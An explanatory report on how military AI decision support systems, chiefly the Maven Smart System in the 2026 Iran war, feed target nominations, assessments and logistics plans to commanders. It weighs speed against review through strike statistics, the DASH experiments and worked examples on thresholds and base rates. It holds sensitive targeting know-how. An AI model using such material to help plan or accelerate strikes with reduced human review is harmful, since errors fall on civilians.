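# Speed and responsibility when military commanders act on AI recommendations for targeting, intelligence and logistics

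## How AI recommendations reach a commander

An AI decision support system is software that gathers data and uses artificial intelligence to suggest assessments, targets, plans or routes, but leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces run these systems in headquarters, where staffs receive more information than they can read and have to turn it into advice a commander can act on. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces relied on in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

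A commander who acts on an AI recommendation is responsible for the result, but often has no time to check how the software produced the recommendation. How much this matters depends on which steps the software handles and what people do before and after them.

### What the software does

The research literature has no agreed definition of these systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a working definition under which a system qualifies if it performs all six functions below.

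| Function | What the software does | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Collects and connects data of many kinds in near real time | Linking a newly bought commercial data feed to existing intelligence reports in the middle of an operation |
| Generate | Produces information and options suited to one user's job | Telling a logistics planner which units will probably run short of ammunition, with ways to resupply them |
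| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer arranging a screen around one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Sending target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture, filtered by what they may see | Removing classified details before a report goes to an ally |
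| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older military systems | Passing fire missions to the system that the Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery |

Only the "generate" function produces what a commander would recognise as a recommendation, but the other functions affect whether to trust one. Ingestion limits the evidence a recommendation can be based on. Automation shortens the interval between an approval and an order to fire, leaving less time for anyone to reconsider.

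"AI" also covers several techniques here. Computer-vision models label objects in images. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, answer typed questions and summarise documents. Optimisation algorithms, like those parcel companies use to schedule deliveries, match aircraft to targets or lorries to loads. These techniques fail in different ways, so a commander doesn't learn much from knowing that "the AI" produced a recommendation.

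### From sensor to order

US Army doctrine describes the path to a strike as "decide, detect, deliver, assess", while joint doctrine uses "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, matches AI methods to each Army phase in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The Army's wording usefully puts a human decision first, since the commander decides what is worth attacking before anyone uses sensors to look for targets.

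Suppose the commander wants to find missile launchers. Intelligence staff assign drones, satellites, radars and listening posts to search for them, and the results go into the decision support system. In 2024, Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources for Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which cites a book on the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson.

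Analysis comes next, and AI now does much of the first pass. A computer-vision model scans the video and puts a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. An analyst looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label.

An accepted detection then has to become a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a particular object or person. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of this step in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Three mouse clicks turned an object on the map into a detection, which then moved into a workflow where the software proposed ways to strike it. Users can also generate whole target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the entries by importance, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role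 in the War on Iran* (2026).

During staff review, intelligence officers vet the target, checking that the information behind the nomination is accurate and current. Others check the target against the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. Military lawyers advise, and planners choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. AI tools now support collateral damage estimates, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. Maven can also rank the available aircraft or batteries by distance, fuel and time to strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to be reliable at "weaponeering", the choice of a weapon to produce a particular level of damage on a particular target, and would leave it to experienced planners.

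Much of this review has been done in spreadsheets and slides, with different headquarters holding different versions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that if one headquarters moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, another may keep planning from the old copy. A single shared database largely removes that problem, but it does not fix stale records, which are entries that were once true and that nobody has checked since the facts may have changed. If anything, it spreads a stale record to everyone at once. Central Command's preliminary assessment found that a stale record was behind the strike on a school in Minab.

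The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or refuses. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the Iran war, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The RUSI paper likewise says that algorithms do not turn raw data into finished, approved targets, but adds that the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign remains unclear. The public record shows that people approved strikes, but not what they looked at or for how long.

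After approval, the system can send the order and target data straight to the firing unit, whose crew carries out the attack. In the battle damage assessment that follows, analysts review in stages what the weapon hit and what effect it had. Klare reports that the software can also process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A mistaken assessment of one strike can therefore directly influence the case for the next.

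### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

How long this takes depends heavily on the kind of attack. Deliberate targeting means attacks planned in advance on listed targets. For air strikes, the US military plans on a 72-hour cycle whose timings date from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the cycle into stages, some of which overlap. Senior officers have 12 hours to settle objectives and guidance. Staff then spend 24 hours developing and ranking targets, 30 hours matching weapons and aircraft to them, and 6 hours writing the air tasking order, which gives each crew its target, timing, refuelling point and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the first aircraft flies.

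Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge too late for the planned cycle, such as a launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Commanders keep a small number of aircraft on alert for these. Neither the planned cycle nor the alert aircraft can easily handle dozens of known targets that suddenly become urgent. There are too many for the alert aircraft, and changing one planned mission disrupts the tankers, escorts and timings of many others. One of the study's authors saw General Tommy Franks lose patience with the delay this causes during the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

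Scheduling software could rework such a plan in minutes, though the study found no tool in service that managed the whole cycle. The slow cycle does give reviewers time to work. A commander whose staff can replan in an hour may use the time saved to strike sooner or to check more, and the study warns of pressure from above to cut both the time and the people.

### Recommending a target and selecting one

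Decision support systems differ from autonomous weapons, though public discussion often confuses the two. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a particular target with no further human decision. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been able to work this way since the 1980s, engaging incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switch on that mode. With Maven, a decision support system, a person selects the detection, compares the options and gives the order.

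After Stanley's demonstration, a former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. The distinction between using AI and letting it run the war is sound, but it depends on how forces use Maven as well as on how Palantir, its developer, built it. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguishes a platform that comes up with targets and gives them to people to review from one that forces do their targeting "off of". The official thought Maven could move from the first kind to the second, and called that "a big deal".

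People control an autonomous weapon mostly by choosing when and where to activate it, while their control over a decision support system depends on how carefully they consider its recommendations before approving them. When they give those recommendations only a cursory look, the system differs less from an autonomous weapon than the definitions of the two imply.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 to address a staffing problem. Stanley (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that intelligence analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Engineers expected computer vision to search the video and alert analysts when something appeared. It did, but the gain was limited because analysts still worked across eight disconnected screens and briefed from slides. The project therefore grew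 into a platform that put the data, detections and next steps in one place.

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over and has remained the main contractor. "Maven" can mean the wider Pentagon programme, which includes the object-recognition models, or the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users work with the models' output. The platform's ownership is slightly unclear. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as government-owned, whereas Stanley introduced it in his demonstration as Palantir's software-as-a-service product.

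The language models inside Palantir's software come from other companies. From late 2024 it used Claude, made by Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk and turning to its competitors. CSIS notes that Palantir describes its software as able to work with many models. The model a commander relies on can therefore change while the interface stays the same, and experience with the old model may be a poor guide to the new one.

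The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with Maven in August 2020. The experiment did not go well, but by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting. The Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth $480 million in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By early 2026, all eleven combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function, had Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. An agreement of 1 October then opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. NATO allies also use it.

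On 9 March 2026, nine days into the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives Maven its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year spending plan. This makes it about as permanent as a Pentagon programme can be, though Congress must still approve the money. Management moved to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Army Colonel Molly Solsbury took charge of the programme there in the summer, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

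Feinberg wrote that the change would ensure rigorous testing and clear lines of accountability. Probasco told DefenseScoop that another reason for the change was to get the armed services to start formal training for Maven, which they had not organised because it was not yet a programme of record. Tens of thousands of people, many of them in a war, were using the system before those arrangements existed.

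Other armed forces are taking a similar approach. Ukraine's Delta combines intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender in targeting, and China is experimenting with AI support for tactical and strategic choices. The RUSI paper also lists Russia and the United Kingdom among the countries using AI in targeting. These systems differ considerably, and Maven gets the most attention here because officials and researchers have published the most about it.

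### Three decisions

An AI system recommends that a commander approve a target, rely on an assessment, or send supplies by a particular route.

Approving a target is the most formal of these decisions. A named officer approves it, and there are lists to check it against. Nobody can reverse the decision once the weapon has hit.

A commander may rely on an assessment without signing anything. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. If the resulting summary describes a brigade preparing to move, the commander may start planning on that basis. Any error in the summary then affects every later choice that relies on it, including which targets to treat as urgent.

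Moving supplies gets less public attention, but the Pentagon is now putting money and effort into it. In September 2026 the Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million to modernise ammunition management (Terrill, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*, 2026). At a conference covered by Harper, Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but had yet to connect its supply chains in the same way. Keeping guns supplied means forecasting what they will fire, finding out what they have left, ordering the difference and choosing how to move it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the stock reports used for this work have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Planning software can still produce a precise delivery schedule from those reports, and the commander has to decide whether to send a convoy based on it.

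## What a faster decision gains and what it costs

A logistics officer can often hold a convoy for an hour while someone phones the gun batteries to ask what ammunition they have left. An officer watching a missile launcher on a drone feed may have only minutes before it fires or drives away. AI shortens the staff work behind both decisions, but the time saved matters far more with the launcher.

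### The case for speed

Commanders must account for targets that move. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and left before US forces could strike them. Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works on AI, uses this example in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) to argue that staffs working by hand often lost valuable targets.

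A faster decision to strike a missile or drone launcher can stop it from escaping and firing again. In the early days of the 2026 war, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. At least seven US troops had died by 11 March, some of them in a drone attack in Kuwait. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that drone attacks had fallen by 83% since the war began and missile attacks by 90%. Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* dates a sharp drop in launches to the first four days. If early strikes on launchers caused that drop, then finding them hours sooner probably saved lives. But these figures can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of the scale of the bombing or of an Iranian decision to hold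 missiles back.

Admiral Cooper said in his statement of 11 March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". There is a good argument for "smarter" as well as "faster". Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his analysts had been too few to process everything they collected, and were "leaving a lot of information on the floor". A staff working by hand gets through only part of the evidence before it has to decide, so faster processing can also give a commander a better-informed decision.

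Pentagon leaders also argue that rivals are accelerating. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, built its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January around this idea. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend). He wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he gave a board that meets monthly the power to waive any requirement not set by law.

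Most of the memorandum is about how quickly the department adopts AI, which doesn't necessarily affect how quickly commanders approve strikes. But Hegseth also ordered "operational cycle-time metrics" for seven priority projects, one of which covers AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. He asked for measures of usage and mission impact too, but not specifically for a count of wrong recommendations.

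Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are working towards weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. That is a strong reason to speed up defence against incoming fire, but a much weaker one to hurry a strike on a building.

### The case for waiting

A commander who holds fire can usually strike later, but a strike can't be undone. A mistaken strike may kill civilians, and it also fails militarily because it uses up a weapon and leaves the real target intact.

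Hurrying a decision can itself cause a mistake. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) recounts that investigators found the system had performed as designed and that its operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress. The crew believed an attacker was closing on them, so every second of delay seemed dangerous. Because they had misidentified the aircraft, they also overestimated the danger of waiting.

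Fast software can bring the same haste to decisions that don't need it. Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on screen. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he had little way of seeing why the software had flagged them. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, though the story doesn't give the number of mistaken targets. Fecteau, who defends AI-assisted targeting, also worries that reviewers will increasingly confirm the software's logic instead of challenging it.

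Slow procedures don't always prevent mistaken strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Both happened despite large staffs and rigorous processes. Delay helps only if someone uses the time to examine evidence that could change the decision. A target nomination that waits unread for six hours is no safer to approve, and the intelligence behind it is six hours older.

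US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, of which Caine described more than 4,000 as dynamic, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Hits Over 13,000 Targets*. That suggests roughly two-thirds did not emerge at short notice. Some of those were still urgent, since an air defence site threatens every aircraft that flies near it, but an hour's delay would seldom have mattered for a factory or a storage bunker.

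### What the tempo figures measure

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The 2003 figure is for the cell that handled time-critical targets, which had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history (Army Times, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*). But the comparison covers only how many people it takes to produce a given output, so we can't tell from it whether 20 people notice as many errors as 2,000 did. *Building the Tech Coalition* gives the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which is 3.6 seconds each if one person considers them in turn.

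Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which draws on an excerpt from her book, attributes the numbers to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency but describes them as targets that US forces hit. The strike totals in the table show that US forces did not hit 5,000 targets a day in the Iran war. The table combines Cooper's count of 11 March with early totals from Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

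| Period from 28 February 2026 | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| To 11 March (12 days) | Over 5,500 | About 460 |
| To 6 April (38 days) | Over 13,000 | About 340 |

The first day's total was only a fifth of Maven's reported capacity, and the average then fell. Something other than the software must have limited the pace, perhaps the supply of aircraft and weapons or a shortage of targets worth hitting. The totals also stop at the April ceasefire. Singh (2026), in *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran*, reported a new series of attacks in July, and Nicastro (2026), in *Iran War Day 253*, reported more in November.

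It is also unclear how much of the early pace came from AI. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but Manson, in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, said the total wasn't necessarily due to AI. Cooper described the opening as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, which US forces planned without Maven. That is far less than a tenfold increase, although the two comparisons may count different things. Planners can also spend months preparing the target list for the first day of a war, so a high count that day doesn't necessarily mean that anyone decided quickly.

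None of these figures measures accuracy. At the ceasefire, Caine listed more than 2,000 command-and-control sites hit and about 90% of Iran's weapons factories attacked, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As US Announces Ceasefire with Iran, Pentagon Says Forces Will ‘Stay Ready’*. His list did not include strikes on the wrong place. The first day's total does not distinguish the strike on the school in Minab from that day's other strikes.

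### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force tested both speed and quality in three 2025 experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, the Air Force found that AI made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

The later two experiments produced more detailed results. In DASH 2, six company teams and one military team watched battle management crews choose weapons for targets that the organisers had already identified. The teams had two weeks to build software to help. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes how the Air Force then compared crews using the tools with crews working alone. In DASH 3, American, British and Canadian personnel worked on broader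 problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship.

| | DASH 2 (summer 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes to produce plans |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Plans in under a minute |
| Quality | Officially on a par with people, but with some unworkable plans | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of the human plans |

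Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the series, said some of the DASH 2 plans contained subtle errors and would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the weapon. According to the official account, one tool produced valid recommendations 70% of the time and would have passed 90% with a single adjustment. At 70%, ten plans would include about seven good ones, more than twice the crew's total output, but somebody would still have to find the three bad ones. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, too many for anyone to read.

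The DASH 3 result is more striking, because the best tool was both faster and right about twice as often. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, adds that the team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, qualifies the result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, set a one-hour limit and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it.

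The developers of the winning tool had also cleaned up all the data in advance, which a wartime staff might not have time for. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example, so organisers introduced its effects by hand. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that developers had fixed that kind of error.

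Even so, wartime headquarters do contain tired, inexperienced people facing unfamiliar problems, and DASH 3 is good evidence that software can help them plan. It doesn't show whether software can tell if a target is genuine, because the organisers supplied the facts in the scenario and a plan counted as valid if it made tactical sense given those facts. A tactically sound plan to bomb a barracks would count as valid even if the building had since become a clinic.

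### When one more check is worth the delay

A commander can set the two arguments against each other with a simple expected-value rule. One more check is worth making when

p · d · L > c · t + (1 − p) · f · V

The left side is the harm the check can be expected to prevent. It is the chance that the nomination is wrong (p) times the chance that the check finds the error (d) times the harm of a wrong strike (L). The right side adds two losses from checking. The first is the loss from delay, at c per minute for t minutes. The second is the expected loss from rejecting a good target, which is the chance that the nomination is right (1 − p) times the chance that the check rejects it anyway (f) times the target's value (V).

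The two cases below apply the same check to an ammunition depot and to a launcher that may be about to fire. All the inputs are illustrative, and harm and value are measured in the same arbitrary unit.

| | Depot | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the nomination is wrong (p) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Chance the check finds the error (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm of a wrong strike (L) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per minute of delay (c) | 0.2 | 5 |
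| Minutes taken (t) | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of rejecting a valid target (f) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of a valid target (V) | 20 | 20 |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **10** | **10** |
| **Expected cost of checking** | **2.98** | **50.98** |

It is worth checking the depot but not the launcher. The answer changes when the loss from delay reaches about 0.9 a minute. A launcher that dangerous would really have a value V above 20, which would only strengthen the case for firing.

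Commanders can also use the rule to decide when to stop checking. If the depot passes its first check, the chance that the nomination is wrong falls from 2% to about 1.1%. A second check of the same quality would then prevent 5.3 units of expected harm and cause about 3, so it is still worth making. If the depot passes again, a third check would prevent only 2.8 units, slightly less than it would cause. This assumes that each check can find errors the others missed. If all three teams consult the same outdated record, the second and third checks delay the decision and catch almost no further errors.

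Estimating p is the hardest part. Armed forces don't publish how often their nominations are wrong, and the rate surely differs between a radar that is transmitting now and a building that an analyst last looked at years ago. The software's own confidence score is a poor substitute because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn, image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. But a rough estimate is sometimes enough. With the other inputs fixed, checking the depot is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.6%, and checking the launcher only when p is above about 10%. A commander who thinks that between 1% and 5% of nominations are wrong would therefore check the depot but not the launcher.

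The harder objection is that L measures dead civilians and lost military advantage in the same units, when there is no agreed way to convert one into the other. A commander who sets L low enough can justify skipping any check. The law limits this, since the duty to verify a target still applies when a calculation favours firing. A large V can't make an unlawful attack lawful, so the rule can only help a commander choose among lawful options.

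Each minute of delay doesn't always do the same harm, either. Waiting may do no harm until the launcher's engine starts, when the chance to strike it may suddenly be lost. The rule also applies to each nomination separately, as though a reviewer were always free to check it. In a busy headquarters, spending ten minutes on one target leaves less time to review others.

### Where the saved time goes

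Review capacity, the skilled time available for checking recommendations, limits all of this. A headquarters with 50 review teams on duty around the clock would have 72,000 team-minutes a day. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day, each can have 72 team-minutes, but at 5,000 targets each gets 14.4. Restoring the original 72 minutes would take 250 teams.

If 20 nominations are wrong, reviewers who catch 70% of the errors in 72 minutes let 6 through, and reviewers who catch 30% in 14.4 minutes let 14 through. These inputs are also illustrative, and the catch rates in particular are assumptions. This comparison favors the faster system because it keeps the number of errors at 20 even though the list is five times as long. If 2% of nominations are wrong in both cases, the longer list has 100 errors and 70 get past review. Better software could offset this by making fewer errors, but at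 a 30% catch rate it would have to cut the error rate from 2% to below about 0.2% to let through no more errors than the slower system.

A headquarters can use the time software saves to work more carefully instead of producing a longer target list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that ammunition planners could review plans and explore alternatives instead of responding faster. Likewise, a targeting staff that still needs only 1,000 targets a day could let software do the sorting and give its people more time with each one.

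Several pressures work against careful review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect leaders who see software move information quickly to underestimate the time and people that good judgement still requires. Users may also assume that the software has cross-checked everything. Staff cuts can remove the reviewers too. The 20-person team that replaced 2,000 people could not staff 50 review teams for even one shift.

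The rewards also favor speed and high strike counts. A commander can announce at a press conference that forces have struck 13,000 targets, and Hegseth's project leaders have to report cycle times every month. When a reviewer finds that a supposed barracks is now a clinic and takes it off the list, the strike total falls by one and the average decision takes slightly longer. Unless someone also counts the errors that reviewers catch, these figures will make their most valuable work look like delay.

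## How AI produces target recommendations, and how they go wrong

A target nomination can be wrong even when most of the software behind it worked properly. For example, a model may correctly detect a vehicle that someone then links to the wrong armed group. Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early mistake can pass through all the later ones. The steps below are typical, but systems differ in how they arrange them and where people intervene.

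| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Satellite images, drone video, radar | Labelled boxes, each with a confidence score |
| Matching | Detections, phone and radio signals, written reports, older records | An entry linking an object or person to an armed group |
| Scoring and ranking | Those entries and the commander's priorities | An ordered list, usually cut off at a minimum score |
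| Checking the no-strike list | Target coordinates and a list of protected places | A warning, or no warning |
| Suggesting a weapon | Target type, location and available units | One or more ways to strike |
| Presenting the nomination | The results of all the earlier steps | The screen or slide that the commander sees |

### Detecting an object

Engineers train a computer-vision model on images that people have labelled, adjusting it until its labels match theirs. The model works best on new images that resemble its training images. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven. Its accuracy can drop below 30% in desert like that of western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change how the ground looks. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian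 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, cites Katrina Manson's book as saying that the first generation of Maven models was at times less than 10% accurate in new terrain.

These figures are hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. An accuracy of 30% could mean that the models found only 30% of the real objects, so the main problem was missed targets, or that only 30% of their labels were right, so 70% of the boxes they drew were around the wrong thing. The figures for the first models are also a poor guide to how often current models fail.

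Deception can cause both kinds of error. An inflatable launcher produces a false detection, and a net over a real launcher may keep the model from detecting it. An enemy who finds a trick that works can use it repeatedly, because every copy of the model has the same weakness.

Even a correct detection doesn't establish that something is a lawful target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars and The Intercept, describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most American surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

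A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If Barakat's account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. The commander had to make that judgement in the middle of a raid.

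### Matching it with other evidence

Matching software links pieces of information that seem to concern the same object or person. It might combine a building in a satellite image with a phone signal from the same street and an informant's report about a weapons store. Place and time are common sources of error. A phone located to within 100 metres could be in any of dozens of flats, and its owner may have given it to a relative. Armed forces can also match faces to names. Andersin (2025), in a legal article on Lavender, discusses a report that Israel used facial recognition to identify Palestinians in Gaza.

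Double counting is harder to see. Two reports that a house contains weapons are much stronger evidence than one, but only if they come from different sources. If both repeat the same informant, the second adds almost nothing, yet software that treats them as independent will raise its score. In the Modern War Institute article, Crifasi describes a study that rejected a statistical method, naïve Bayes, for this kind of mistake. The method treated an object's speed, altitude and heading as unrelated, although they tend to vary together.

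### Scores, base rates and thresholds

The software may give each entry two scores, one for how likely it is to be a real target and one for how important it would be to strike. These are easy to confuse on a ranked list. A suspected headquarters may rank above a confirmed lorry park because a headquarters matters more, even though the evidence for it is weaker.

A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. To find out, someone has to gather many detections with that score and count how many were correct. If nine in ten were, engineers call the model calibrated. It may not stay calibrated when it is used in a different landscape or the enemy starts using decoys. Crifasi adds that the same study dismissed two other methods, random forests and generative adversarial networks, because neither could produce an explanation for its targeting solutions. An analyst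 given a score without an explanation can check little except the original evidence.

Even a well-tested detector can produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. A detector finds 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 civilian ones. It produces 90 true detections and 99 false ones, so fewer than half its flags are right.

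The proportion of buildings that are real targets, called the base rate, matters as much here as the detector's quality. In a district where half the 10,000 buildings are military, the same software would produce 4,500 true detections and 50 false ones, so about 99% of its flags would be right. A developer could truthfully report that figure from a test on army bases, but it would badly mislead a commander about to use the software in a city.

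Independent evidence can make target recommendations much more accurate. Suppose analysts check each of the 189 flagged buildings in the city for military radio signals, and the check confirms 80% of the real targets and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 72 real targets and 5 false ones, so 94% of the remaining flags are correct. The improvement disappears if the second source is the same information in another database.

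Someone also has to choose the threshold, the minimum score at which the software flags a building. The table shows three thresholds for the same detector in the same city. The middle row is the setting described above, and the other two are illustrative.

| Threshold | Military buildings flagged | Civilian buildings flagged | Share of flags that are right | Military buildings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
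| High | 60 | 10 | 86% | 40 |
| Middle | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |
| Low | 98 | 495 | 17% | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 30 more military buildings but also flags 89 more civilian ones, about three for each extra military building. Lowering it from middle to low finds only 8 more military buildings and flags another 396 civilian ones, about 50 for each. A commander who asks for a longer target list may not realise how quickly this trade-off worsens.

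A low threshold can be sensible if analysts have time to examine every flagged building before a strike. But unless they catch every error, lowering the threshold exposes more civilians to attack, while raising it leaves more enemy positions intact. Choosing the threshold is therefore a military decision, even if it appears on the screen as a technical setting. An engineer may have chosen the default without knowing the city, the kind of target or how many reviewers would be on duty.

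### Checking the no-strike list

Before a nomination goes further, software or staff compare its coordinates with the no-strike list. This check can miss a protected site even when the list is accurate. For example, the list may record a hospital as a single point at its main gate. A search within 50 metres of the target may then miss the hospital if the aim point is a ward at the far end of the site. Different spellings of a name can also prevent a match.

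Information may also fail to reach the people who need it, as happened before the 2015 strike on the Kunduz hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the gunship's crew had taken off without the no-strike list, and that a failure of the aircraft's electronic systems then cut off updates in flight. The crew gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters shortly before firing. Staff there had access to the list but didn't realise the location was on it.

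The opposite problem occurs when everyone has the list but an entry is out of date. US databases still placed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its old address when NATO bombed the new building in 1999. A faster search would not have corrected that entry, or the one behind the Minab strike.

A search of the no-strike list that finds no match is also weak evidence that a building is military. These lists mainly cover places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, because no force can list every home and shop in a city. If 6 of the 99 civilian buildings in the earlier example were on the list, a perfect check would remove those 6 and leave 93, so staff who treated "no match" as clearance would be relying on a check that could not protect most of the civilian buildings.

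### Suggesting a weapon and presenting the result

The software then matches the target to a weapon and a unit that can deliver it. If an earlier step wrongly identified a basement as a reinforced bunker, the software may propose a heavier bomb, which would endanger more people next door. Estimates of civilian harm depend on assumptions about who is inside, so a figure for a school at night would be far too low for the same school at ten in the morning.

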